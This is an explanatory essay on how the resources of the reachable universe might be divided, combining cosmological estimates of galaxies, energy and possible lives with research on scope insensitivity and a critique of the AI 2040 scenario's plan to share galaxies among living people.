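# Allocating Resources on an Astronomical Scale and Whether Human Values Can Guide It

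## How much there is to divide, and what it takes for a value to decide

The allocation of astronomical resources is a problem in ethics about what a civilisation should do with other stars and galaxies if it becomes able to settle them. It covers who should get them, when to use their energy, and which minds to run on the computers they could power. The problem draws on cosmology to estimate the resources and on moral philosophy for principles to allocate them. Several of the main estimates come from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg all worked.

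Interest in AI has made the problem look less remote. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that machines far more intelligent than people could speed up research enough to make space accessible to automated, self-copying spacecraft. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks spacecraft could travel near the speed of light within a year or two of AI agents taking over invention. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which quotes her, calls for harder thinking about what it takes to build such technology.

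People developed their norms about sharing and saving while managing harvests, estates and national budgets. One galaxy's starlight exceeds the world's energy use by a factor of more than 10²⁴. It is an open question whether those norms can rank one use of a billion galaxies above another.

### How far a civilisation could get

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and on the standard model of cosmology the expansion is speeding up. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light leaving Earth today can never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the gaps ahead of it will widen faster than it can close them. The galaxies within that distance make up the reachable universe, which Ord calls the "affectable universe", and a civilisation leaving Earth now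 could still get to them. Telescopes can in principle see out to 46.4 billion light years, so less than 5% of the visible galaxies are within reach. The reachable region is also shrinking, and in about 150 billion years it will hold only the 55 galaxies that gravity binds together around the Milky Way.

Ord calculates from a recent estimate of galaxy density that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These are upper limits that assume travel at the speed of light. The distance a civilisation can reach is proportional to its top speed, and volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter.

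*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) instead bases its estimates on particular spacecraft. These probes carry a self-copying payload of 30 grams, coast to another galaxy, brake with rockets and build what they need on arrival. They could reach 116 million galaxies at 50% of light speed, about 762 million at 80%, and about 4.1 billion at 99%. The lowest figure is about one twentieth of what Ord's cube rule would give. Most of the gap arises because expansion gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, while Ord assumes that travellers stop and accelerate again along the way. The two papers also start from different counts of galaxies.

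Launching takes little energy by comparison. For the fusion-braked probes at 80% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that two launches at every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's output, gathered by a swarm of solar collectors built from the planet Mercury. This figure depends heavily on the tiny payload. With a 500-tonne replicator, which is closer to an engineer's 1980 design, the launches would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output, still a short time on the timescale of galaxies.

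All these distances depend on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord notes that the picture stays roughly the same if w is between −1 and −1/3. If w is above −1/3, there is no finite limit on the galaxies we could reach, and if it is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms.

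Results from DESI, a large survey that maps the history of cosmic expansion, have cast doubt on the assumption. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, report compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one model, they find a 93.8% preference for a future transition that might end with the universe collapsing. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) accepts that the data favour a departure from the standard model but argues that they do not show its cause, since a modified law of gravity could produce the same expansion history. Twenty billion galaxies remains a reasonable working figure, but if it is wrong, there may be no fixed limit on reach, or a collapse may limit the time available.

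### Energy, computation and lives

*Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies* (2025) puts humanity's power use at about 1.5 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Ord estimates that all the stars in the reachable universe give off 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The total energy in the reachable universe, counting mass as energy, is about 10⁷⁰ joules, but 69% of that is dark energy, which nobody knows how to tap. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as energy, if anyone could build the machinery. The usable share is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten, even when the total is known more precisely.

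Estimating how much computation a given amount of energy could support requires further assumptions. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), an essay on the cost of delay, counted only the local supercluster of galaxies and estimated that it could support about 10³⁸ digital lives per century. These are the lives of minds run on computers, and for argument's sake the estimates count their welfare like anyone else's. Bostrom (2014), in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, included every star that probes could reach. The passage assumes that collectors around each star would power computers running close to the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the book, reports the total as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives.

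That works out at 10²⁷ operations for a century of life. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* assumes that each star performs 10⁴² operations a second, about a hundred-thousandth of what Bostrom's totals imply, but also that a mind needs less computing, at 10¹⁶ operations a second. Over a stellar lifetime of 10¹⁸ seconds, these figures give roughly 10⁵⁵ lives. The two rough estimates are within a factor of a thousand of each other partly because their differences cancel.

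Estimates for biological people vary more, because they rest on different assumptions about where people will live. Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has or could have a habitable planet, with a billion people on it for a billion years, each living a century. With 10²⁰ stars, that gives 10³⁵ lives. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, assumes people live in habitats built in space and scales up from what sunlight supports on Earth, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ people around a star like the Sun. Sustaining such populations across billions of galaxies for a trillion years or more gives about 10⁴⁵ lives. Newberry's digital estimate assumes that 1% of the starlight is used and that each mind needs 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, which gives 10⁵⁴ lives.

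| Quantity | A familiar amount | The reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 1, the Milky Way | 116 million to 4.1 billion at 50–99% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg); 20 billion at light speed (Ord) |
| Stars | 1, the Sun | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ (Bostrom); 10²¹ to 10²³ (Ord) |
| Power | 1.5 × 10¹³ watts, world use | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of starlight (Ord) |
| Energy | 5 × 10²⁰ joules, a year of world use | 10⁷⁰ joules in all forms, mostly unusable at present (Ord) |
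| Computation | 10²⁷ operations, one emulated life | At least 10⁸⁵ operations (Bostrom) |
| Biological lives | 8 billion now, about 100 billion ever | 10³⁵ (Bostrom); 10⁴⁵ (Newberry) |
| Digital lives | None known | 10⁵⁴ (Newberry); 10⁵⁸ (Bostrom) |

These figures estimate how many lives could exist, not how many will. They also leave out competition from other civilisations. Bostrom assumes there are none, and if the economist Robin Hanson is right that fast-expanding aliens are common, humanity's share would be much smaller. The figures could also be too low, because computers would run more efficiently in a colder, later universe. One published physical bound on total computation is about 10¹²⁰ operations. A few orders of magnitude either way make little difference to most of the ethical questions, because even the low estimates are far outside human experience.

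### Three curves that fit the same experience

Let x be a number of equally good lives and V(x) the value of their existing. Value could grow with the number of lives in several ways. The simplest rule is linear value, under which twice the lives, or twice the resources, is always twice as good. With logarithmic value, each doubling adds the same amount of good, without limit. Saturating value approaches a ceiling, near which further lives add almost nothing. In the formulas below, k is the number of lives at which the logarithmic and saturating curves begin to bend, and the worked figures use one trillion for k.

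| Curve | Formula | Value of 10¹⁰ lives | Value of 10¹⁴ lives | Value of 10⁵⁸ lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | V(x) = x | 1.000 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁵⁸ |
| Logarithmic | V(x) = k ln(1 + x/k) | 0.995 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Saturating | V(x) = k(1 − e^(−x/k)) | 0.995 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹² |

(The "1 +" in the logarithmic formula makes zero lives worth zero. The equal gain from each doubling, about 0.69k, sets in once x is far above k.)

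The curves stay within about half a percent of one another up to ten billion lives, which is more than the present population of the world. No study of human choices is precise enough to detect a difference that small. At 10⁵⁸ lives, the linear value is some 44 orders of magnitude above the logarithmic one. The logarithmic and saturating values differ only about a hundredfold there, but doubling the number of lives again adds 690 billion to the logarithmic value and practically nothing to the saturating one.

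The choice of a trillion is arbitrary, and past experience can't determine where a late bend in the curve should fall. If the curve bent at a thousand lives, people would have noticed long ago from how they treat disasters and wars. They would not have noticed a bend at a trillion, and a bend at 10²⁰ fits past experience even better while raising the ceiling by a factor of a hundred million. Real judgments are messier than any of these curves, since people's answers often change little when the number affected changes a great deal, which psychologists call scope insensitivity.

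The shape starts to matter for decisions once outcomes are uncertain. The usual tool is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so that EV = p₁V(x₁) + p₂V(x₂) + … Newberry uses it to argue that even someone who gives large-scale settlement of the Solar System one chance in a million should expect 10²¹ future lives from it, because a settled Solar System would hold 10²⁷. This calculation values lives linearly, which can lead to fanaticism, the view that a large enough prize at a tiny probability beats any sure good.

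On all three curves, a 10% chance of saving 20,000 lives has about twice the expected value of saving 1,000 for certain. The curves disagree when the choice is between 10⁴⁵ lives for certain and a 10% chance of 10⁵⁸. The gamble is then worth a trillion times as much as the certain option if value is linear, but the certain option is worth about seven times as much as the gamble if value is logarithmic, and ten times as much if it saturates. If all of someone's past choices fit all three curves, those choices don't show which option to take.

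### When a value gives an answer

A value gives determinate guidance on a choice when its ranking of the options stays the same however we resolve questions that evidence cannot settle, such as how to extend a value curve. The gamble on 10⁵⁸ lives fails that test, but some other choices at the same scale pass it. All three curves rise throughout, so on each of them 10⁵⁸ good lives for certain rank above 10⁴⁵ for certain, though on the saturating curve the gain is too small to justify any noticeable sacrifice. Scale alone therefore does not make guidance indeterminate. The problem arises when a choice requires trading a larger amount against something else that people value, such as safety or a fair division.

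The same test applies to AI systems. A learned value is a disposition, acquired from human text and later training, to prefer some outcomes over others. Nearly all the choices described in that text involve amounts on the left-hand side of the curves, where the curves coincide. A system asked about galaxies will still answer, but its answer may reflect an accident of training. If a second system trained on the same evidence extends the curve differently and reverses the ranking, neither answer is determinate guidance.

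There are two opposed views on whether human values can guide decisions at this scale. The first is that they give no answer at all. When Bostrom's passage appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader of *How big is the cosmic endowment* wrote that they could not "picture a society of even 100 billion people". The reader compared this to a medieval monk receiving a true prophecy of the year 2000, and asked how, in practice, the monk is supposed to care about those descendants. The objection is partly about imagination, and that part seems weak, because a monk who cannot picture an airport can still judge that a famine in the year 2000 would be bad.

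Another reader made a better argument for the same view, pointing out that the estimates presuppose short-lived individuals much like humans. The reader asked how anyone would compare their lives with a future of swarm-like beings in which the individual is not what matters. Shulman and Bostrom (2021) similarly observe in *Sharing the world with digital minds* that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. Past practice offers little help in deciding a fair share for a person who can quickly make a million copies of herself.

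The opposing view is that general principles apply at any scale because they don't mention amounts. Impartiality is the main example. If a life counts the same whoever lives it, and wherever and whenever they live, then it counts the same in a distant galaxy, and the trillionth life there counts as much as the first. Bostrom reasons this way when he represents the happiness of each emulated life as a single teardrop of joy and says the drops could fill the Earth's oceans over and over. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* applies the same principle, with less comfortable results. Minds that get far more well-being from each unit of resources could make the world better from an impartial point of view, but they could also make common norms much more demanding for everyone else.

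Bostrom and colleagues look for changes of emphasis that people with many different outlooks should accept once astronomical resources are available, whatever weight each outlook gives to, say, equality today. This lets them avoid choosing a moral theory. If they are right, existing values can at least indicate which way priorities should shift, but dividing galaxies also requires knowing how far.

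Impartiality alone does not establish linear value. The saturating formula depends only on the number of lives, so swapping one person for another leaves the value unchanged, and in that sense it is as impartial as the linear formula. A defender of linear value must also assume that the worth of one more life does not depend on how many others exist elsewhere. Many people find that obvious when the others live in the next town. If value saturates, that assumption is false, and the good of creating a happy person here could shrink almost to nothing because of crowded galaxies she will never see. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to accept linear value even at that scale, but the reason rests on a judgment about a case with 10⁵⁸ people, which is the kind of judgment that proponents of the first view distrust.

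## Paying to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds

One well-known survey seems to show that human values stop scaling with the number of lives at stake at a few thousand lives, long before a trillion. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in Georgia what their households would pay each year to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. People told that the payment would save 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88.

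This is the standard example of scope insensitivity. If what people say they would pay shows what they value, saving a hundred times as many birds is worth about a tenth more, and a second galaxy might add almost nothing to the value of the first. Their answers don't support that conclusion if they are mistakes or measure something other than value.

### The oil-pond survey

Exxon paid for the research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to price the damage by contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people what they would pay for something with no market price. If people offered about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, that would help Exxon argue that the method was unreliable. The researchers write that Exxon did not influence how they ran the studies, and Desvousges recalls that he expected the survey to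 pass the test.

Each of the 1,205 shoppers saw only one of the three numbers, assigned at random. They read that 8.5 million waterfowl used the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States, and that some died each year in uncovered oil ponds. A new regulation would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. The questionnaires differed only in the number of deaths and in how they described it as a share of the flock. *Scope insensitivity*, a page by the animal advocacy group Animal Ethics, divides the average payments by the number of birds to get the prices in the last column.

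| Birds saved each year | Share of the flock, as described | Mean answer | Median answer | Implied price per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The researchers left out 29% of the answers, mostly from people who gave no number or who wrote zero in protest, for instance because they thought the oil companies should pay. They got much the same result with other exclusion rules. In a companion survey, answers were also similar whether the question was about preventing damage from small oil spills only or from all spills.

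The bird survey had a lasting effect on American practice. In 1993 a US government panel listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that make such a survey unreliable. Economists still disagree about how much responsiveness is adequate. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016), for example, is a reply to later work by Desvousges.

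Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, accepts that surveys can produce answers that barely change with the amount being protected, but argues that careful design usually prevents this. He counts more than 30 tests that, like the bird survey, gave different numbers to separate groups. He also rechecks the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's earlier report that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Reading the amounts off Kahneman's graph, Carson finds a difference of about 50%.

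Carson argues more generally that respondents may not be valuing what the researcher has in mind. If one group hears that buying a habitat will protect two endangered species and another hears that it will protect five, the first group may reasonably assume that the other three species benefit too. The percentages in the bird survey raise a similar doubt. A shopper who judged the problem by its share of the flock would have had little reason to pay more for "less than 1 percent" than for "much less than 1 percent", even though it meant ten times as many birds.

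### When the numbers are human lives

The amount people say they would pay depends more on the number of human deaths than on the number of birds, but it still rises far more slowly than the number of deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes a survey about chlorinated drinking water in which the stated risk rose 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The amount people would pay rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The essay also cites a study in which Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect.

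David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) kept the number of lives saved constant and changed the size of the group in danger. *Scope Insensitivity*, a review by Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) of how people value lives, reports that participants saw more benefit in saving 4,500 refugees from a camp of 11,000 (41%) than from a camp of 250,000 (about 2%). In a related experiment, participants said a possible cure would have to save far more lives to deserve funding if the disease killed 290,000 people a year than if it killed 15,000.

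Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called this pattern psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way a candle is less noticeable in a bright room than in a dark one. Dickert and colleagues write it as R = X × Nᵇ, where R is the total response, X is the response to one person, and N is the number of people at risk. If every life counts equally, b is 1. Under numbing, b is between 0 and 1. With b at 0.5, a hundred times as many people at risk would bring ten times the response. The drinking-water figures imply a b of about 0.22, and the first and last bird figures imply about 0.02.

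In some cases people's response even falls as the number of lives at stake rises. Slovic proposed a curve of this kind, which he called psychic numbing, to describe the weak public reaction to atrocities such as the genocide in Darfur. In a 2014 study by Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues, people's compassion declined as soon as more than one child was in danger.

Few people seem to endorse such curves when shown them. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 participants in Vienna to imagine distributing up to €5,000 in a village with a food shortage, and showed them three graphs of how aid could depend on the number of hungry people. About three quarters chose the straight line, the rest chose the numbing curve, and nobody chose the one that declined. The same participants then chose between a project that would save 102 of 115 people and one that would save 105 of 247. About two thirds of those who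 answered preferred to save the 102, which is inconsistent with the straight line because the other project would save more people. The sample was small and the projects differed by only three lives, so this is modest evidence of inconsistency.

Disaster relief offers non-experimental evidence involving millions of people. Haiti received more than $3 billion in aid after the 2010 earthquake, which affected about 3 million people. Pakistan received $2.2 billion after floods that year affected about 20 million. That is roughly $1,000 per affected person in Haiti and $110 in Pakistan. Dickert and colleagues caution that aid may have been easier to deliver in Pakistan, so the gap doesn't show by itself that donors valued the victims differently.

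The largest number of victims in any of these experiments is 290,000 deaths a year, in the disease study. The bird questionnaires mentioned 8.5 million waterfowl, but only as background. In *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, Rottman and Young (2019) asked how wrong it would be to destroy the entire planet, but only to catch participants who weren't paying attention. The three value curves are still practically identical at 290,000 lives, and Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ digital lives is more than 52 orders of magnitude larger.

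### Why the numbers have so little effect

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions about galaxies. One is that people picture a single victim and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. In the bird survey, the picture might be "a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in black oil, unable to escape", a description Yudkowsky takes from Kahneman and his co-authors. The picture is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue more broadly that dollar answers to such questions express attitudes rather than economic preferences. On their view, someone who answers $80 is using dollars to rate how bad it is for birds to die in oil.

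Experiments that manipulate feeling give this account some support. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich (2004) asked for donations to save either one panda or four. People who saw cute photographs offered about as much for one panda as for four, while people who saw dots in place of the pandas offered much more for four.

*Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which 1,617 participants compared two people or companies that had done the same kind of thing in different amounts. In one, Jackie had spent 200 hours either cleaning graffiti off walls or spraying it on, and Kris had spent 100 hours doing the same. Participants rated how much more praise or blame Jackie deserved, from 1 (equal) to 7. The average was 3.71 for cleaning and 2.77 for spraying. The difference in amount also mattered more for good acts than for bad ones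 when people had donated or stolen food, and when companies had rescued or killed 400 or 700 animals. Participants who judged bad acts reported relying more on feeling. Tan and colleagues offer this as the explanation but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The ratings concern how good or bad the people or companies were, not how good or bad the outcomes were.

If people respond to a single image, their choices about galaxies will depend on what each option brings to mind. One settled galaxy and a billion settled galaxies might both evoke the same image, such as a street on a distant planet. People could then prefer a plan presented with one inhabitant's story to a plan without a story that provides for a billion times as many people. If the asymmetry that Tan and colleagues found carries over to outcomes, people would also be less sensitive to the number of galaxies destroyed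 than to the number filled with happy lives.

Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested instead that people are buying moral satisfaction, the sense of having done their duty. They pay until they feel they have done enough, and how much that takes depends on their character and finances. Economists have objected that motives don't matter as long as people really would pay. Carson quotes Glenn Harrison's reply, "I call my utility 'jolly'", meaning that renaming the benefit doesn't change what people will buy. That seems right for predicting purchases, but it is less convincing as a way to learn how much the birds matter, because the payment would measure the buyer's satisfaction. Someone dividing up galaxies might get the same satisfaction from giving away one as from giving away a million.

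The third account is that people judge numbers by their ratios. Under Weber's law of perception, the smallest difference people notice is a constant fraction of the starting amount. Going from one galaxy to ten would then feel as large a step as going from a billion to ten billion. People who judge by proportion might also prefer saving most of a small cluster of galaxies to saving a small share of a large one, even if the small share contained more lives. Under this account, unlike the other two, people would still give some extra weight to larger numbers, however large they get.

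The experiments can't show how strong that pull would be. Yudkowsky describes the usual finding as logarithmic, with each tenfold increase adding the same amount to the payment, while the formula in Dickert and colleagues multiplies the response by a constant factor each time. Both can fit the two drinking-water payments exactly. After fifty more tenfold increases, the payment would reach about $221 under the logarithmic rule, which adds about $4.11 each time, and more than a trillion dollars under the other. Nobody would pay either amount based on such an extrapolation, but the two rules could lead to opposite rankings of a gamble on galaxies.

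### Whether a weak response means a weak value

Animal Ethics treats people's answers about the birds as a plain error. If people wanted to help as many birds as possible and valued each bird equally, they should have offered a hundred times as much to save 200,000 as to save 2,000. This diagnosis depends on those two assumptions, and a defender of saturating value might reply that each bird is worth less when there are more of them.

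That reply doesn't fit the survey. A saturating or logarithmic curve describes the value of all the birds that exist, and the shoppers were considering deaths from a flock of 8.5 million. If each additional bird is worth less than the one before, the first death is the smallest loss and each later death is a larger one. Losing 200,000 birds must be at least a hundred times as bad as losing 2,000. If each doubling of the flock adds the same value, for example, it is about 101 times as bad. Diminishing value therefore makes the nearly equal answers harder to explain, and the survey is not evidence that the value people place on lives levels off after a few thousand.

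Part of the explanation may be that a household's budget limits what it can pay, however much it values the birds. At 4 cents a bird, saving 200,000 would cost a household $8,000 a year, and the typical household in the survey earned between $25,000 and $50,000. The researchers would have discarded an answer that high from anyone earning less than $32,000, and the largest answer they kept for 200,000 birds was $1,000. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* makes the same point about swans. Paying $100 to save ten of them doesn't commit anyone to paying $1,000,000 to save 100,000, because each further dollar hurts more than the last. But tight budgets can't fully explain the answers, because the median was only $25, and most households that could pay $25 for 2,000 birds could have found $50 for 200,000.

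The same reader suggests that people offer what they think is a fair share of a solution's cost. When Desvousges and colleagues tested their questionnaire, many people in discussion groups similarly estimated the cost of the programme rather than its worth to them. The researchers added wording to discourage this, but some shoppers may have done it anyway. A shopper who based an offer on the cost of the netting would have had no reason to offer more when it saved more birds.

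It is also unclear whether people offered too little to save 200,000 birds or far too much to save 2,000. The United States had more than 90 million households in 1991. If each had paid $80 to save 2,000 birds, the total would have been over $7 billion a year, or more than $3 million a bird.

People neglect scale less when they can compare the numbers. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, Kevin Boyle, one of the original researchers, points out that each person in the bird survey saw only one number, unlike shoppers in a market, who can compare alternatives. He cites work by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato in which people who could choose among different levels of a benefit were more sensitive to its size. Hsee and colleagues have also proposed asking people to value one life before asking about many, so that they notice and correct the inconsistency.

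Direct comparison doesn't remove the effect entirely. Dickert and colleagues cite research in which people still preferred to help a larger share of victims even after someone pointed out that this meant helping fewer victims. Comparison can also distort answers, since people like to appear consistent and may raise their second answer for that reason. Side-by-side answers are still better evidence of considered values than answers to an isolated number. They support the judgment that saving more lives is better, but they don't establish how much better.

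Some people may have a good reason to respond weakly to numbers, because they care about the survival of a species or a people. Dickert and colleagues treat group survival as a legitimate aim alongside the equal value of lives. In their model, each life counts the same until losses threaten the group, after which each further life counts for more. None of the bird questionnaires described losses near that point, so someone who cared only about survival would have given the same answer to all three. Concern for survival can therefore explain why the answers varied little with the number of birds, but not why they averaged about $80, since someone with only that concern should have answered close to zero.

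At the scale of galaxies, someone who wants humanity to survive has a strong reason to support enough settlements that no single disaster could destroy them all, but much less reason to care whether there are a million or a billion more. It would be a mistake to criticize her for neglecting the larger number, because she never claimed to judge outcomes by how many lives they contain.

Some moral objections also depend little on amount. In three studies with 426 adults, Rottman and Young compared judgments of harm with judgments of impurity, which included sacrilege and deviant sexual acts. They varied the extent of both by similar amounts, such as punching one person or 20, and inappropriately touching one corpse or 20. In the first study, increasing the extent of the act raised ratings of wrongness by about 15 points out of 100 for harms and only 4 for impurities. People who judge an act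 impure seem to react mainly to whether it happened at all. Someone who regards settling an untouched galaxy as a desecration may object to settling the first one almost as strongly as to settling a billion, and her indifference to the number would be part of the value she holds.

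## Sharing out galaxies among living people in the AI 2040 proposal

Dividing the reachable universe among people alive today looks easier than deciding what 10⁵⁸ lives are worth, because each person gets a fraction. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, includes a scheme of this kind. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

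### How the scheme works

The scheme appears in the scenario's epilogue and in a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, a contributor, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the team kept it out of the main text because they worried that details such as how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The account below is based on comments by the project's authors and contributors and on critics' writing, especially the essay *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026).

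Living people would receive claims on space resources. One reader describes each person's allotment as about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which implies equal or nearly equal shares. People could sell their claims, perhaps after a waiting period that the supplement describes as somewhat paternalistic. The authors suggest setting aside 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. They also suggest releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on.

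Owners would have to respect a set of universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture. AI 2040 acknowledges that even advanced AI might need to think hard about exactly what counts as either. A critic asked why, if AI systems could settle that, the negotiators wouldn't first have them work out what an ideal civilisation looks like. One of the authors replied that leaving most such questions to the AI systems is basically the right approach, and that the epilogue was meant as a detailed, concrete example of a possible solution.

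Releasing the resources in stages would put only a small share of galaxies out of reach at first, because a millennium is less than a hundred-millionth of the time before only the Milky Way's group is left in reach. But if each wait is ten times the last, the tenth stage comes after 10 billion years. By then, on Ord's figures, a ship leaving Earth could no longer reach most of the galaxies it could reach today. Someone would have to send probes to the unallocated galaxies much earlier and hold those galaxies in trust.

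### One person's share

With a population of 8 billion, each person's share depends mainly on how fast the spacecraft can go. The table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts for the slower speeds and Ord's for light speed. It shows shares before any deduction for altruists.

| Top speed | Galaxies in reach | Galaxies per person | Per person in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 1 among 69 people | 1 among 690 people |
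| 80% | 762 million | 1 among 10 people | 1 among 105 people |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 1 between 2 people | 1 among 20 people |
| Light speed (upper limit) | 20 billion | 2.5 | 1 among 4 people |

Dividing Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars equally among living people gives each person between 125 billion and 12.5 trillion. One person's share of the starlight is 5 × 10³⁶ watts, more than 10²³ times the power humanity now uses. With expansion at light speed, giving a tenth of the galaxies to altruists would reduce everyone else's share from 2.5 galaxies to 2.25.

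It is less clear what someone on Earth could do with a share. A probe sent to a galaxy near the edge of the reachable universe can't bring anything back, because the expansion of space will have carried the Earth out of its reach. The owner could decide what the probe builds there, or send a copy of herself, but for most of the galaxies in the table she could give instructions only once and would never learn the result.

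### Whether people should be able to sell their claims

The main criticism in *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* is that tradable claims would make today's wealth permanent. People who are rich when superintelligence arrives could buy other people's galaxies, and their descendants or copies would hold them forever. The critic compares this with the privatisation of Russian industry in the 1990s. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a small group controlled the companies.

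One weakness of the comparison is that many Russians sold during an economic collapse, while Alexander describes a citizen's dividend in Plan A that reaches $1.6 million per person a year by 2035. People with that income would have no urgent need for cash. Buyers might also struggle to afford everything on offer. Total world wealth in 2026 is roughly $500 trillion, and spending all of it on 20 billion galaxies would pay an average of only $25,000 per galaxy.

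Ignorance could still lead people to sell cheaply. Someone who prices space as the Georgia shoppers priced birds would ask about as much for a whole galaxy as for one star system, so a buyer who understood the difference would get her galaxy for far less than it was worth. A waiting period would give sellers time to get advice, but it wouldn't make the buyers less wealthy.

Inequality in galaxies may also matter more than inequality in houses or yachts. The critic argues that a second mansion adds little to a life, but usable energy can prolong it. On this view, someone with one galaxy is "permanently sentenced to die roughly 1000x sooner" than someone with a thousand. A galaxy's stars emit about 2 × 10⁵⁴ joules of light over their lifetimes. If a digital mind needs 20 watts, as Newberry assumes, one galaxy could keep it running for about 3 × 10⁴⁵ years and a thousand galaxies for about 3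 × 10⁴⁸.

Those figures assume that one mind can use all the energy, which is doubtful for galaxies far apart. Once the expansion of the universe has separated them, energy in one can't prolong a life in another. The owner of a thousand scattered galaxies could have a copy of herself in each, with each copy living about as long as someone with one galaxy. To live one life a thousand times as long, she would have to gather the material together before expansion made that impossible. The objection therefore applies best to galaxies close enough to combine.

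Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* takes a more relaxed view of inequality. Alexander argues that even if a few oligarchs end up owning space, one of them will probably give some of it away, and the worst case for everyone else is owning a terraformed moon. The disagreement depends partly on how the value of a life grows with its length, which nobody knows for lives this long. If the value levels off, 3 × 10⁴⁵ years may be practically as good as a thousand times that, and Alexander is right that the poorer person has little to fear. If it grows in proportion to length, she is missing 99.9% of what her rich neighbour has.

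A political objection, which doesn't depend on that question, is that someone with a thousand galaxies might use them to gain control over people with only one. A commenter on the critic's essay argues that property is power and that inequality past a certain point keeps growing because the rich pay for laws that favour them. The critic agrees this could happen but wants to show that permanent inequality would be bad even if the poor kept everything they were promised.

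The critic proposes preventing this by making the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. American law already treats organs, Social Security benefits and most pension rights this way. The usual objection is that such a ban blocks trades that would benefit both sides. The critic replies that people already accept limits on selling their own future, such as the ban on selling oneself into slavery.

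The ban would also be hard to define. The critic expects that almost everyone would find a use for their share, if only to "mine it and send the output home to Earth." But an owner who may sell each year's output could probably sell all future output too, and the buyer would then not need the title. If a galaxy can't send anything home, its owner could do the equivalent of selling it by promising to build whatever the buyer wants there. To prevent this, the law would have to stop people from acting on certain instructions from others, which goes well beyond a ban on selling organs.

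The critic's other proposal is to leave most of space unallocated. The first 1,000 light years would go to owners now, and a later competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light years. This is much more cautious than releasing a tenth of the reachable universe at a time, because the first shell lies entirely inside the Milky Way and covering the reachable universe would take about 16.5 million shells. If politics required the first allocation to favour the rich, they would get a tiny part of one galaxy, rather than the 2 billion galaxies they would get if the first allocation were a tenth of the reachable universe.

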